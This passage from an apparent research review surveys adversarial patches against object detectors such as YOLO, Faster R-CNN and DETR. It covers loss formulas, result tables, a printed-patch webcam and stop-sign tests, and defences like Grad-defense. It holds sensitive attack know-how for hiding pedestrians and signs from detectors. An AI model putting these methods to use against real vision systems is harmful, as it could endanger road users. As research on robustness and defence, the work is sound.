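Lee and Kolter also changed what the patch optimises. In their notation, $\delta$ is the patch, $A(\delta,x,t)$ is image $x$ with the patch pasted in under transformation $t$, $h_\theta$ is the detector and $J$ its loss. The DPatch update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\nabla_\delta J\big(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,\hat{y}\big),$$

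and theirs is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

DPatch lowers the loss for $\hat{y}$, the false label that contains only the patch, while Lee and Kolter's update raises the loss for $y$, the label for the real objects in the image. Their update is ordinary PGD, averaged over images and transformations, and they describe it as a fairly direct use of existing methods. It is also close to the formula that Liu and colleagues printed but, by their own description, did not follow.

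Lee and Kolter compared their attack with DPatch on YOLOv3, using COCO images of 416 by 416 pixels. They used three confidence thresholds because mAP depends on the threshold below which the detector discards boxes.

| Patch | Threshold | mAP without patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped, top left corner | 0.001 | 55.4 | 9.21 | 0.25 |
| | 0.1 | 50.3 | 7.23 | 0.10 |
| | 0.5 | 40.9 | 4.88 | 0.05 |
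| Clipped, random position | 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| | 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| | 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

DPatch loses most of its effect when its pixel values are clipped to the valid range, and Lee and Kolter call the clipped version only marginally better than a random image. Their own patch also becomes weaker with valid pixels, but it still removes about three quarters of the detector's score at the lowest threshold. In their conclusion, they report a drop from 55.4 to single digits, but those scores come from different thresholds. The single-digit score in the table, 7.2, was measured at a threshold of 0.5, where the detector scored 40.9 without a patch.

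The two halves of the table differ in more than clipping. The unclipped patch was always in the corner and measured 120 by 120 pixels, about 8 per cent of the image. The clipped patch also had to work at random positions, at sizes from 80 to 120 pixels, and under slight rotations and changes of brightness. These extra demands could have caused much of DPatch's decline. In 2022, however, Labarbarie and colleagues clipped DPatch but kept it in one corner, at 100 by 100 pixels, and it lowered YOLOv2's AP for people only from 76.13 to 71.42. DPatch is therefore weak with valid pixels even in a fixed position, and Lee and Kolter's objection holds up.

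Lee and Kolter compared the two losses using different update rules. Their update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount at each step, whereas the DPatch update uses the gradient itself. Part of the gap in results may come from this difference, though they also tried random restarts and other settings for DPatch without much improvement.

### One cell dominates DPatch's loss

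Even without clipping, DPatch levelled off in Lee and Kolter's experiments, while the new attack came close to zero. They suspect that the false label is the reason. Its only box is at the patch, which falls into a single cell of YOLO's grid, and the box responsible for that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, detecting other objects as well adds little to the loss. Those objects may still contribute through their objectness, but not through their positions or classes, because the false label contains no box or class to compare them with.

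Suppose an image contains four pedestrians and the loss starts at 10, with 8 coming from the detector's failure to recognise the patch and 0.5 from each pedestrian it still reports. The detector stays fixed while the optimisation changes the patch's pixels. Once the detector recognises the patch, the loss falls by 80 per cent, to 2, but all four pedestrians are still in the output. Lee and Kolter found that, in practice, the detector often reported the patch with high confidence and kept reporting the real objects.

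When the loss uses the true labels, each pedestrian's cell contributes to it, and the loss rises most when the detector finds none of the pedestrians. Hiding all four is then the direct aim of the optimisation, whereas before it was a side effect of promoting the patch.

Hiding objects raises this loss, but so does making the detector report objects where the labels show none. This is easiest to do on the patch itself, where the attacker controls every pixel. Lee and Kolter's plots show that their patch, too, attracts most of the candidate boxes. The clipped patch developed zebra stripes, and at the lowest threshold zebras had the lowest AP of all classes, 1.27. Repeated false detections of zebras on the patch could explain this, though Lee and Kolter do not count them.

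### The webcam test

Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and filmed it in natural light with a standard webcam, while YOLOv3 processed the video in real time. When the patch came into view, YOLOv3 stopped detecting objects elsewhere in the picture. The attack also worked on moving objects, as long as the patch stayed still. To their knowledge, this was the first demonstration of a patch that suppressed detections without overlapping the objects.

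The patch generally had less effect on objects farther away. When it was at the side of the picture, Lee and Kolter had to enlarge it to suppress distant detections, and even then the detector still found some objects it had been confident about. This matches what Li and colleagues found with their faint background patches, but it does not fit Liu and colleagues' claim that location makes no difference.

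The paper documents the test with still images and a video. It does not report the share of frames in which objects disappeared, the distances involved, or a comparison with a blank sheet of the same size. Lee and Kolter suggested that a well-made sign on the pavement could hide pedestrians, cars and street signs from an autonomous car all at once. Their test makes this conceivable, but such a sign would fill far less of a car camera's view than a sheet of paper in front of a webcam, and it might have to hide people on the other side of the road.

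### What the scores prove about non-overlapping patches

Lee and Kolter describe their patch as not overlapping the objects. In the clipped experiment, however, they placed it at random anywhere in the image, without excluding positions where it would cover an object. A patch 100 pixels wide, placed at random in an image of 416 by 416 pixels, overlaps a centred object 100 pixels wide about 40 per cent of the time, and one 200 pixels wide about 90 per cent of the time.

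Most of these overlaps are small, and averaged over all positions the patch covers only about a tenth of either object, so covering alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 55.4 to 13.8. But an optimised patch that covers a corner of a pedestrian can do more than hide that corner, because its pixels lie close to the centre of the boxes that fit her. The published average combines these cases with cases where the patch was well away from every object. DPatch avoids most of this problem by placing the patch in a fixed corner of the image, where few objects reach, but its best scores came from unclipped pixels.

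Labarbarie and colleagues designed their test to separate the two cases. They fixed the clipped patch in the top left corner and used only images in which no labelled object touched it. Lee and Kolter's method reduced AP for people from 76.13 to 10.56, but when Labarbarie and colleagues ignored all detections on the patch, AP rose to 74.36. The detector had reported people on the patch and, by this measure, had lost hardly any of the real ones. Ignoring detections on the patch also raised the AP for DPatch, from 71.42 to 75.01.

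So for people in these images, nearly all of the damage came from false detections. The result does not rule out hiding, however. Labarbarie and colleagues kept every box with a confidence above 0.0005, and AP depends only on the order of the boxes. AP may therefore not fall even when a pedestrian's box loses enough confidence to be discarded at an ordinary threshold. This may explain why objects could disappear in front of Lee and Kolter's webcam while hiding hardly affected AP in the later test. The experiments also differ in the version of YOLO, the images and the size of the patch in the picture.

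Lee and Kolter did not test their patch on other detectors. When Labarbarie and colleagues tested it on a second YOLOv2 network with different weights, AP for people was 60.35 with false detections counted and 75.42 without them. Even the patch's ability to attract false boxes depended on the particular network, and the patch had almost no hiding effect that could transfer.

Li and colleagues provide the clearest early evidence that a patch can affect objects it does not touch, because they kept a gap between their changes and the objects and measured how the effect declined with distance. They, too, reported mAP rather than misses, and their method recomputes the pattern for every image. Their patches also transferred poorly between detectors. Patches made on the VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN cut that detector's mAP from 62.4 to 41.9, but lowered YOLOv3's only from 49.0 to 48.7. No one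 had yet shown a universal patch that reliably hides distant objects.

### From papers to software

Both attacks nevertheless became easy to reuse. Liu and colleagues released code for DPatch. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for testing models, later added an attack called RobustDPatch. The library's release note, reproduced by PyUp, a site that tracks changes to Python packages, describes a robust version of DPatch with improvements such as expectation over transformation. Lee and Kolter had added that technique in their attack, so RobustDPatch keeps the older attack's name but includes part of its critics' method.

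Armory, a test bed for attacks and defences, uses Robust DPatch as a baseline attack on object detectors. Its published results list missed objects and false detections separately, and they show that a larger drop in mAP does not always mean more hiding. On one set of 25 images, Robust DPatch lowered mAP from 0.74 to 0.32, but the share of objects that the detector missed rose only from 15 to 18 per cent, while false detections rose from 3.6 to 30.3 per image. On a second set of 25, which Armory labels as a test of disappearance, mAP fell only from 0.74 to 0.63, but misses rose from 25 to 34 per cent.

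Another baseline in the same tables, Adversarial Patch, was much stronger and made the detector miss 98 per cent of the objects in the second set. The documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, *art.attacks.evasion*, attributes an attack of this name to the paper by Brown and colleagues. Whether the optimisation uses a detector or a classifier evidently makes a great difference, but the two baselines ran with different optimisation settings, so the gap does not show which method is better in principle. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* reports a 56 per cent success rate for Robust DPatch on a targeted task, compared with 99 per cent for a version of PGD restricted to the patch area.

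Armory's tables do not show where the patches lay relative to the objects, so even when 98 per cent of objects were missed, many of the misses may have occurred because the patch covered the object. HEART's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks*, a guide for people who test and evaluate models, warns of this problem. RobustDPatch is a standard tool in the sense that researchers can run it from a library and compare defences against it, but whether a given run tests the non-overlapping task depends on where the experimenter allows the patch to go.

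## Scene context as the route of influence, 2019 to 2020

The original tests of DPatch and the Lee–Kolter attack did not settle whether a patch can hide objects it does not touch. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether a square patch in the corner of an image could make YOLOv2 miss every instance of one class, such as "person", while it still detected everything else. They believed such a patch would work through context, and they tested this idea on versions of the detector that use less context.

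Even ordinary objects can disturb detections at a distance. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of one photograph and pasted them into another. An elephant pasted into a living room made a Faster R-CNN detector stop detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room. They also slid pasted objects across 29 images and checked whether the detections of the original objects still matched. At a fairly loose standard of matching, the pasted object disturbed them at 20.6 per cent of positions, or 4.5 per cent when positions where it covered any of the originals were left out.

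One cause they proposed is that the features a detector uses to score a box include information from outside it. In one image, YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything except the cat's pixels corrected the label to "cat", and adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". A patch optimised to change the label should have a larger effect than random noise.

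### A patch that may not touch its target

Saha and colleagues used images from Pascal VOC 2007 at 416 by 416 pixels. Their patch measured 100 by 100 pixels, less than 6 per cent of the image, and always had its top left corner at pixel (5, 5). For each of the 20 classes, they kept only the images in which no instance of that class overlapped the patch. For people, this left 1,286 of 2,097 images. The paper's mAP is therefore the mean of 20 scores, each from a different set of images.

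A hiding attack can lower either the objectness or the class probability, and Saha and colleagues chose the class probability. For an image $x$ and a target class $c$, their description amounts to

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{i \in G_c} -\log P_i\big(c \mid \text{object};\; x \odot (1-m) + z \odot m\big).$$

Here $z$ is the patch, and the mask $m$ is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, so the expression after the semicolon is the image with the patch pasted in. $G_c$ contains the grid locations that match a real instance of the class. The optimisation starts from a black square and clips the pixels to $[0, 1]$ after every step.

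The sum includes only locations that contain a real instance, so a false detection on the patch cannot increase it. The Lee–Kolter loss lacked this protection.

### How AP can fall with nothing hidden

A patch may still attract false detections as a side effect, and these can lower AP even when the detector finds the real objects as confidently as before. If an image contains one person and the detector finds that person with a confidence of 0.90, AP is 1. A false "person" detection on the patch with a confidence of 0.95 would rank first and cut AP to 0.5.

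To rule this out, Saha and colleagues deleted all false detections overlapping the patch before computing AP. In their view, an attacker can produce such detections without exploiting context, and missing pedestrians is worse in a self-driving car than detecting too many.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, independently raised the same objection. They placed patches on people's faces and optimised them to suppress detection of those faces. The patches came to look like faces, even when optimisation started from a picture of a lemon. On the easiest test images, one patch reduced recall from 73.4 to 2.7 per cent and precision from 99.0 to 2.7 per cent. AP would mix these two effects, and they called it an unfair measure of a patch's effect on a face detector. A later defence paper, *Defending Object Detectors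 against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022), reports a disappearance rate and the number of hallucinated boxes separately from mAP.

Even with the correction used by Saha and colleagues, AP does not count misses. They kept every box with a confidence above 0.005, so a person whom the detector would drop at an ordinary threshold can still count as found, as in the test by Labarbarie and colleagues. False boxes away from the patch can also lower AP.

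### What the corner patch did

The first experiment optimised a new patch for every image, which lowered YOLOv2's mean average precision (mAP) across the classes from 76.04 to 55.42. Three controls in the same corner had almost no effect: mAP was 76.33 with a white square, 76.20 with random noise and 75.93 with a patch showing an out-of-place object. Since covering the corner with a white square did not lower mAP, the optimised patch worked by adding misleading content, not by hiding content useful for detection.

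For the second experiment, Saha and colleagues split each class's images in half, optimised one universal patch per class on the first half and tested it on the second. The score fell from 76.85 to 56.24, surprisingly about as much as with patches tailored to each image. This is probably because the tailored patches received far less optimisation, at most 250 steps each. The universal patch for aeroplanes received 68,000 steps, ten on each of its 68 training images in each of 100 rounds.

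Larger universal patches reduced mAP much more than smaller ones. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels left mAP at 76.47, a loss of 0.4 points, and one of 75 by 75 left it at 72.25. At 100 by 100, the loss was 20.6 points. The unclipped DPatch had worked almost as well at 20 pixels as at 80, and this contrast is another sign that its effect came from its extreme pixel values.

The averages conceal very large differences between classes.

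| AP on unseen images | No patch | Universal patch for that class |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 79.25 | 29.66 |
| Train | 87.59 | 42.07 |
| Cat | 80.59 | 44.41 |
| Person | 75.41 | 65.20 |
| Sofa | 76.96 | 72.04 |
| Dining table | 77.39 | 77.12 |

Saha and colleagues do not explain the differences between classes. The four classes that lost least were dining tables, sofas, bottles and chairs, which tend to appear in rooms full of related objects. Perhaps a single corner patch cannot outweigh so much supporting context. Aeroplanes often appear against an empty sky, which gives the patch less context to outweigh. But televisions also appear in furnished rooms, and their AP fell by almost 29 points. Some classes also had few test images, with 106 for dining tables and only 36 for sheep.

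Labarbarie and colleagues later ran the Lee–Kolter attack on YOLOv2 with a patch of the same size in the same corner. Ignoring detections on the patch, they found that the attack hardly lowered AP for people. The patch of Saha and colleagues had lowered it by about 10 points. The two studies used different images and optimisation, but the gap would be expected if optimising the older loss had mostly served to create false detections.

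In a third experiment, Saha and colleagues tested YOLOv2 on KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. The detector had been trained on Pascal VOC, and its scores without the patch were modest. With the patch, AP fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. The patch was again in the top left corner, where cars and people hardly ever appear, so overlap does not explain the drop.

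Saha and colleagues suggest that an attacker could paste such a patch on a wall or a bumper, or hack a roadside billboard to display one. Their experiments don't test this, because they added the patch digitally, always at the same position and size, and didn't vary the angle or light.

### Missing objects and renamed ones

An attack on the class probability may make the detector mislabel an object instead of failing to detect it, as Thys and colleagues had found with patches held in front of the body. AP for people counts a mislabeled person as a miss, although a car that brakes for any obstacle might still stop.

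Saha and colleagues showed that a corner patch can be optimised to make a detector label objects as a chosen class. For each class, they took 500 images that contained no instance of it and optimised a separate patch for each image to make the detector assign that class to every object. They scored the output against false labels that gave every object the target class. The mAP on these labels rose from 0 to 18.61, so the patches changed the predicted class of quite a few objects, though far from all.

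Another variant lowered objectness, which suppresses boxes of every class. With 2,000 steps per image, mAP fell from 76.04 to 58.49, so a patch in the corner can lower the detector's confidence that any object is present. The classes responded differently to the two attacks: AP for cats fell to 57.25 under the attack on class probability but only to 71.91 under the attack on objectness.

The paper gives less evidence for its claim that the patch spares other classes. The tables report AP only for the attacked class, and the formula has no term that protects the others. Several example images show other objects still being detected, but they do not establish how often this happens.

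### Taking the context away

If the patch works through context, it should fail against a detector that uses little of the image beyond each object. Saha and colleagues built such a detector by replacing all the filters after the sixteenth layer of YOLOv2 with 1 × 1 filters. Each of these filters combines features from only one position, so the later layers no longer widen the receptive field. The universal patch had no effect on the altered network, whose mAP was 59.55 without the patch and 59.57 with it.

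Some of this follows directly from the architecture. In the original YOLOv2, the receptive fields of the final outputs span the whole image. The layer sizes imply that each output in the altered version can draw on a region only about 180 pixels across, which puts more than three quarters of the grid cells out of reach of any corner patch of this size, however well optimised. The experiment confirms that influence from the corner has to travel through the wide later layers, and matches the prediction that limited receptive fields protect against outside patches. It doesn't show what kind of contextual knowledge the patch exploits, such as which objects usually appear together.

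The protection lowered clean mAP by about 17 points. Saha and colleagues attribute the drop to smaller filters, which reduce the network's capacity, and to a fixed receptive field that is too narrow for large objects. The scores by class support the second explanation. Clean AP fell from 76.96 to 43.04 for sofas and from 87.59 to 54.52 for trains, but only from 79.47 to 73.98 for cars. Much of the drop therefore comes from a receptive field too small to cover a large object, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much accuracy a detector gains from an object's surroundings.

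### Training a detector to look inside the box

A better defence would allow each output to use as much of the image as its own box covers. Saha and colleagues call their version Grad-defense. For a detection of class $c$ in box $B$, let $y^c$ be the confidence and $A^k_{ij}$ the activation at position $(i,j)$ in channel $k$ of the sixteenth layer. They compute

$$\beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|, \qquad \hat{\beta}_{ij} = \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(i,j)\in B} \hat{\beta}_{ij}.$$

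The first quantity measures how strongly the confidence responds to a small change at each position. Dividing by the total turns these values into shares that add up to 1. The loss is the negative of the total share inside the box. If 60 per cent of the influence comes from inside, the loss is −0.6, and it reaches its minimum of −1 when all the influence does. Training adds this loss to YOLO's usual one.

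Grad-defense kept nearly all of the clean accuracy, 76.09 against 76.85 for the ordinary YOLOv2. Under attack it scored 64.84, against 56.24 for the ordinary model, so it prevented a little under half of the accuracy loss.

They also tried changing the training data instead of the loss. They cut a labelled object out of one random image, pasted it at the same location in another and blurred its edges, so a cow might appear in a kitchen. A detector trained on these images should learn to rely less on an object's surroundings. The table compares these defences with several others from the same paper.

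| mAP | No patch | Universal patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Later filters cut to 1 × 1 | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0.0 |
| Grad-defense | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Out-of-context training data | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| Penalty on gradients at the pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.8 |
| Training on attacked images (30 steps per patch) | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.0 |

Grad-defense has the best score in both conditions. Out-of-context training made the detector less sensitive to the patch, but clean accuracy fell by 11 points, which cancelled out the benefit. Adversarial training, where the detector learns from images that already contain patches, did not help. Patches take so many steps to optimise that the detector probably saw only weak ones during training. Training with stronger patches, made with 2,000 steps, took almost six days and produced an even worse detector.

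There are two reasons to be cautious about the Grad-defense result. First, the loss depends on shares of influence, so training can lower it by making the detector more sensitive inside the box without making it less sensitive outside. Second, the attack follows gradients, which training has made relatively small in the region where the patch lies. A patch found another way, for example by optimising it on the undefended network, might do more damage than the reported 64.84 indicates. Saha and colleagues do not report such a test.

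They did test simpler defences against an attacker who knows about them. A separate network recognised images with a patch 98.27 per cent of the time. When they optimised the patch against that network as well, the network's success rate dropped to 5.54 per cent, and the patch still reduced mAP to 57.66. Blurring the image raised mAP under attack from 56.24 to 71.53, but a patch optimised with the blur lowered it to 53.25. Defences that find and mask the patch, which others developed from 2021 on, are open to the same kind of adaptation.

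### Accuracy against robustness

Saha and colleagues argue that context makes detectors more accurate but also gives attackers a way to influence them. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) reached the same conclusion for networks that label street scenes pixel by pixel. They changed only the static parts of a scene, such as road and buildings, and tried to make the network label cars and pedestrians as background. The changes were faint and specific to each image, but Nakka and Salzmann measured how the effect declined with distance.

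When the altered pixels could lie right beside the targets, the attack succeeded on 64 per cent of the target pixels for FCN, an early network that uses little context, and on 90 per cent for PSPNet, a later one that summarises wide areas of the image. When the altered pixels had to stay at least 100 pixels away, success fell to 0 for FCN but only to 60 per cent for PSPNet. PSPNet was more accurate on clean images, with a mean IoU of 0.73 against FCN's 0.66.

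Accuracy itself does not make a network vulnerable. How far a network carries information across the image predicts its vulnerability better than its score on clean images does. DANet, another of the networks tested, was only slightly more accurate than FCN, at 0.67, yet the attack from 100 pixels away succeeded on 43 per cent of its target pixels. Grad-defense lowered clean mAP by less than one point, which also suggests that robustness need not require a large loss of accuracy.

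Removing context has a second drawback, because context can also expose an attack. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a system that learns which objects and backgrounds belong together. If an altered stop sign makes Faster R-CNN report a speed limit sign, the nearby pedestrian crossing no longer fits the label, and the system flags the detection. It separated altered from unaltered regions with a score above 0.95 in most tests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they assumed that the attacker alters the object or region whose detection goes wrong. They did not test a patch outside the object, which corrupts the surroundings that the system relies on.

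### Context in the detectors of 2025 and 2026

Recent tests suggest that detectors newer than YOLOv2, with more training data and different architectures, still depend a good deal on an object's surroundings. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of COCO photographs and placed them, unaltered, on other natural backgrounds. They tested five detectors, including the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR. The number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227 per cent, while false detections became rarer.

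AP understated the increase in misses. Faster R-CNN kept 89 per cent of its AP while its misses more than tripled, and YOLO26 kept 93 per cent while its misses rose by 159 per cent. In the patch experiments of 2018 and 2019, AP had instead overstated how well the patches hid objects.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also looked at all candidate boxes, whatever their confidence. On the least suitable backgrounds, the share of objects with at least one well-fitting box fell by 22.5 per cent, but where such a box still existed, its confidence was only 3.3 per cent lower. So unfamiliar backgrounds hurt detection mainly by preventing the detector from forming a good box. This is consistent with Limberg and colleagues' maps of YOLOv4, in which the outputs for a box's position and size drew on a wider area than the confidence did. An outside patch might therefore displace a pedestrian's box more easily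 than it could lower the box's score.

The unnatural look of pasted objects might explain some of the misses, but Zlotnikov and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in unaltered photographs. Detectors missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects in the scenes that suited the objects least than in scenes of middling fit. They also did slightly worse in the scenes that suited the objects best than in those of middling fit, so more familiar context does not always help.

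In *Stranger Things* (2026), Gairola, Xie and colleagues sorted COCO photographs by which objects appear together, for example a dog with a frisbee or a dog with a spoon. Co-DINO, an attention-based detector, scored 9.5 AP points lower when the combination was unusual. The gap was 5.4 points for a version with a larger network and 6.3 for Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description. Position also matters. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), Grounding DINO repeatedly overlooked the same kind of computer-generated object in certain parts of a street scene but found it in others.

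The newer papers give more reason to think that this dependence can be reduced without losing accuracy. Gairola and colleagues trained Co-DINO on images with pasted-in objects that were unlikely to appear alongside what was already there. One version raised overall AP on COCO from 51.8 to 52.9 and narrowed the gap between usual and unusual combinations of objects from 9.2 to 8.5 points. On computer-generated scenes, the gap shrank from 6.3 to 2.1. Zlotnikov and colleagues enlarged YOLO's training set by roughly 9 per cent with about 11,000 altered images, and AP on clean images improved by between 1.1 and 2.6 per cent.

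Out-of-context training had lowered clean accuracy by 11 points in Saha and colleagues' experiments. The newer methods may have had a different result because they mix a smaller number of unusual scenes into ordinary data, whereas Saha and colleagues trained on a whole set of such composites. Neither of the 2026 studies tested its retrained detectors against an adversarial patch, so a detector that has become better at recognising a dog beside a spoon may still fail when someone has optimised the pixels beside the dog.

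## Attention layers and long-range influence, 2020 to 2026

In a purely convolutional detector, a sign on the pavement can affect a pedestrian's score only through many layers of small filters, and its influence fades with distance. An attention layer lets every position in the image draw directly on every other, so a patch in a corner is one step away from every object. Saha and colleagues had protected YOLOv2 from a corner patch by narrowing its later filters. Adding attention has the opposite effect, and experiments since 2020 show that it can expose a detector to patches far from their targets.

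### Queries, keys and values

A detector with attention usually begins with a convolutional network, which turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The attention layer computes three new vectors from each of them: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query $q_i$ at position $i$ with the key $k_j$ at every position $j$, and turns the results into weights with the softmax function:

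$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

The raw scores $s_{ij}$ are again called logits, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The weights for each position add up to 1, so the output $z_i$ is a weighted average of the values $v_j$ from the whole image. The formula has no term for distance, but detectors usually add position information to the feature vectors, so a trained model can still favour nearby positions.

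Suppose that an image has 850 positions and that the pedestrian's query gives the same logit to all of their keys. Each key then gets 1/850 of the attention, or 0.12 per cent. If a patch raises the logit of its own key by 10, that key's share becomes

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 849} \approx 0.96.$$

The other 849 keys, including those on the pedestrian, share the remaining 4 per cent. The share of the patch's key rises very unevenly. An increase of 2 gives it less than 1 per cent, an increase of 4 gives it 6 per cent, and an increase of 6 gives it 32 per cent.

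### The same detector with and without attention

A non-local block is an attention layer that engineers can insert into an ordinary convolutional network. It adds its weighted average to the features it receives, so a pedestrian's features remain, mixed with whatever the patch contributes. In 2020, Huang, Wang and colleagues put one into Faster R-CNN and attacked the detector with and without it (*New Threats against Object Detector with Non-local Block*).

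Their disappearing attack targeted stop signs. For each detector, they optimised a universal patch to minimise the sum of the stop-sign probabilities over all region proposals, using 721 frames from five videos filmed from cars. They pasted the patch into 4,073 frames from 36 videos, at 1.5 times the sign's height below the sign. The patch was 1.5 times as wide and as tall as the sign. They counted the attack as successful on a frame if the detector missed at least one stop sign that it had found without the patch.

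Their appearing attack tried to make the detector report boats, which none of the videos contained, somewhere other than on the patch. If $\phi$ is the set of candidate boxes that overlap the patch, and $P_j$ is the probability that the detector assigns to a class in box $j$, the loss for each frame was

$$-\varepsilon \sum_{j \notin \phi} \log P_j(\text{boat}) \;-\; (1-\varepsilon) \sum_{j \in \phi} \log P_j(\text{background}),$$

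with $\varepsilon$ at 0.4. The first term rewards boats away from the patch, and the second penalises detections on it.

| | Faster R-CNN | With a non-local block |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs detected without a patch | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Frames in which the patch hid a stop sign | 7.6% | 52.7% |
| Frames with a false boat that did not touch the patch | 0% | 53.5% |

The block improved detection by two percentage points and made the disappearing attack about seven times as successful. Huang and colleagues counted missing signs, so false detections can't explain this result, although they could explain many of the mAP scores of 2018 and 2019. They did not test a plain square of the same size, so some of the misses may not have needed an optimised pattern.

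The false boats also affect how researchers measure hiding. Saha and colleagues ignored boxes on the patch, which works for the ordinary Faster R-CNN because all its false boats touched the patch. With the non-local block, more than half of the frames had a false boat away from the patch, and this correction would leave those boats in the score.

Huang and colleagues also moved the stop-sign patches around without optimising them again. They tried 121 positions on a grid centred on the sign, up to about 7.5 sign heights or widths away in each direction. Without the block, success exceeded 10 per cent only very close to the sign. With it, most positions gave more than 30 per cent, and beyond the sign's immediate surroundings the rate stayed roughly level until the edges of the grid. (In the central position the patch covered the sign, so that result says nothing about influence at a distance.)

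They explain the plateau with a simplified block that has one feature per position and uses plain products as weights. If $x_i$ is the feature at position $i$, $N$ the number of positions and $W_g$ a learned weight, then

$$y_i = \frac{W_g}{N}\, x_i \sum_j x_j^2, \qquad \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_m} = \frac{2W_g}{N}\, x_i x_m \quad (m \neq i).$$

The influence of position $m$ on another position depends on the features at both, but not on the distance between them. Dividing by $N$ makes the influence of any ordinary position small, but a patch can compensate by producing a large $x_m$. Patches succeed more often close to the sign because there they also act through the convolutional layers.

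The physical test used a printed stop sign 19.3 cm across and a printed patch 28.5 cm across, filmed outdoors with a smartphone. Over six pairs of videos, each with one video with the patch and one without, the detection rate for stop signs fell from 89.9 to 47.6 per cent according to the paper's table, or from 87.2 to 48.0 per cent according to its text. In four further pairs, the boat patch raised the share of frames with a false boat detection from 0.8 to 31.3 per cent. The stop-sign patch was below or in front of the sign at no fixed distance, and the test did not include a blank sheet for comparison. The results suggest that the attack still works when the patch is printed, but they do not establish at what range.

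### One key for every query

DETR (Detection Transformer) relies much more heavily on attention. Its encoder, a stack of attention layers, mixes information across the whole feature map. A decoder then reads the result through a fixed set of learned "object queries", each representing one possible detection. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) points out that DETR has no dense map of objectness scores and no non-maximum suppression. DETR may therefore have fewer spare boxes than YOLO that could still detect a pedestrian if a patch suppressed the best one.

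In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) showed that a small patch can pull the attention of nearly all positions in DETR's encoder towards itself by changing one key. In trained models, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away, so moving the patch's key towards the queries raises its dot product with all of them at once.

A one-dimensional example shows why the clusters matter. Suppose all queries lie near −3 and all keys near 3, so that every logit is about −9. If a patch moves one key from 3 to −1/3, that key's logit with every query rises by 10, to about 1. Among 850 keys, this is enough to give it 96 per cent of the attention. If half of the queries lay near 3 instead, the same move would lower the key's logit with those queries from 9 to −1, and they would give the patch almost no attention.

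Lovisotto and colleagues found in simulations that the attack becomes easier when the input features have an average far from zero, which separates the two clusters. Larger weights and longer vectors also make it easier, because they amplify small changes. DETR's training produces large weights. In its encoder, training raised the maximum factor by which the product of the query and key matrices could stretch a vector from about 1.3 to between 8 and 50, depending on the layer.

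An attack that follows only the detection loss tends not to exploit this weakness, because the softmax is nearly flat for a key that has little attention. In the example above, the first two units of extra logit gained the patch less than 1 per cent of the attention. In most of the layers that Lovisotto and colleagues examined, the gradient through the attention weights was roughly 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. PGD therefore mainly changes what the patch's position contributes and hardly changes how much attention it gets.

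Their remedy was a loss on the logits themselves, before the softmax flattens the gradient. For one attention head (a layer runs several in parallel, each with its own queries and keys), it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{kq} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{q_j \cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $n$ is the number of queries and $i^*$ is the position of the patch. The attacker maximises this average, after rescaling the queries and keys so that different heads are comparable. For DETR, Lovisotto and colleagues used only the first encoder layer and the head with the largest value. They usually combined this loss with a detection loss that pushed every prediction towards "background".

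### A patch of less than one per cent

Researchers tested four versions of DETR, two of which have feature maps with twice the resolution, on 100 COCO images resized so that the shorter side was 800 pixels. The largest patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64 per cent of the image, and its centre was 80 pixels from the top and left edges. They optimised a separate patch for each image with 1,000 steps of PGD. To exclude detections of the patch itself, they ignored any box with more than half of its area under the patch.

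| mAP with a 64 × 64 patch | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, finer map | ResNet-101 | ResNet-101, finer map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
| Detection loss only | 34.91 | 17.67 | 31.76 | 34.71 |
| Attention loss only | 29.52 | 15.03 | 2.05 | 10.18 |
| Both losses | 21.03 | 7.34 | 2.07 | 4.19 |

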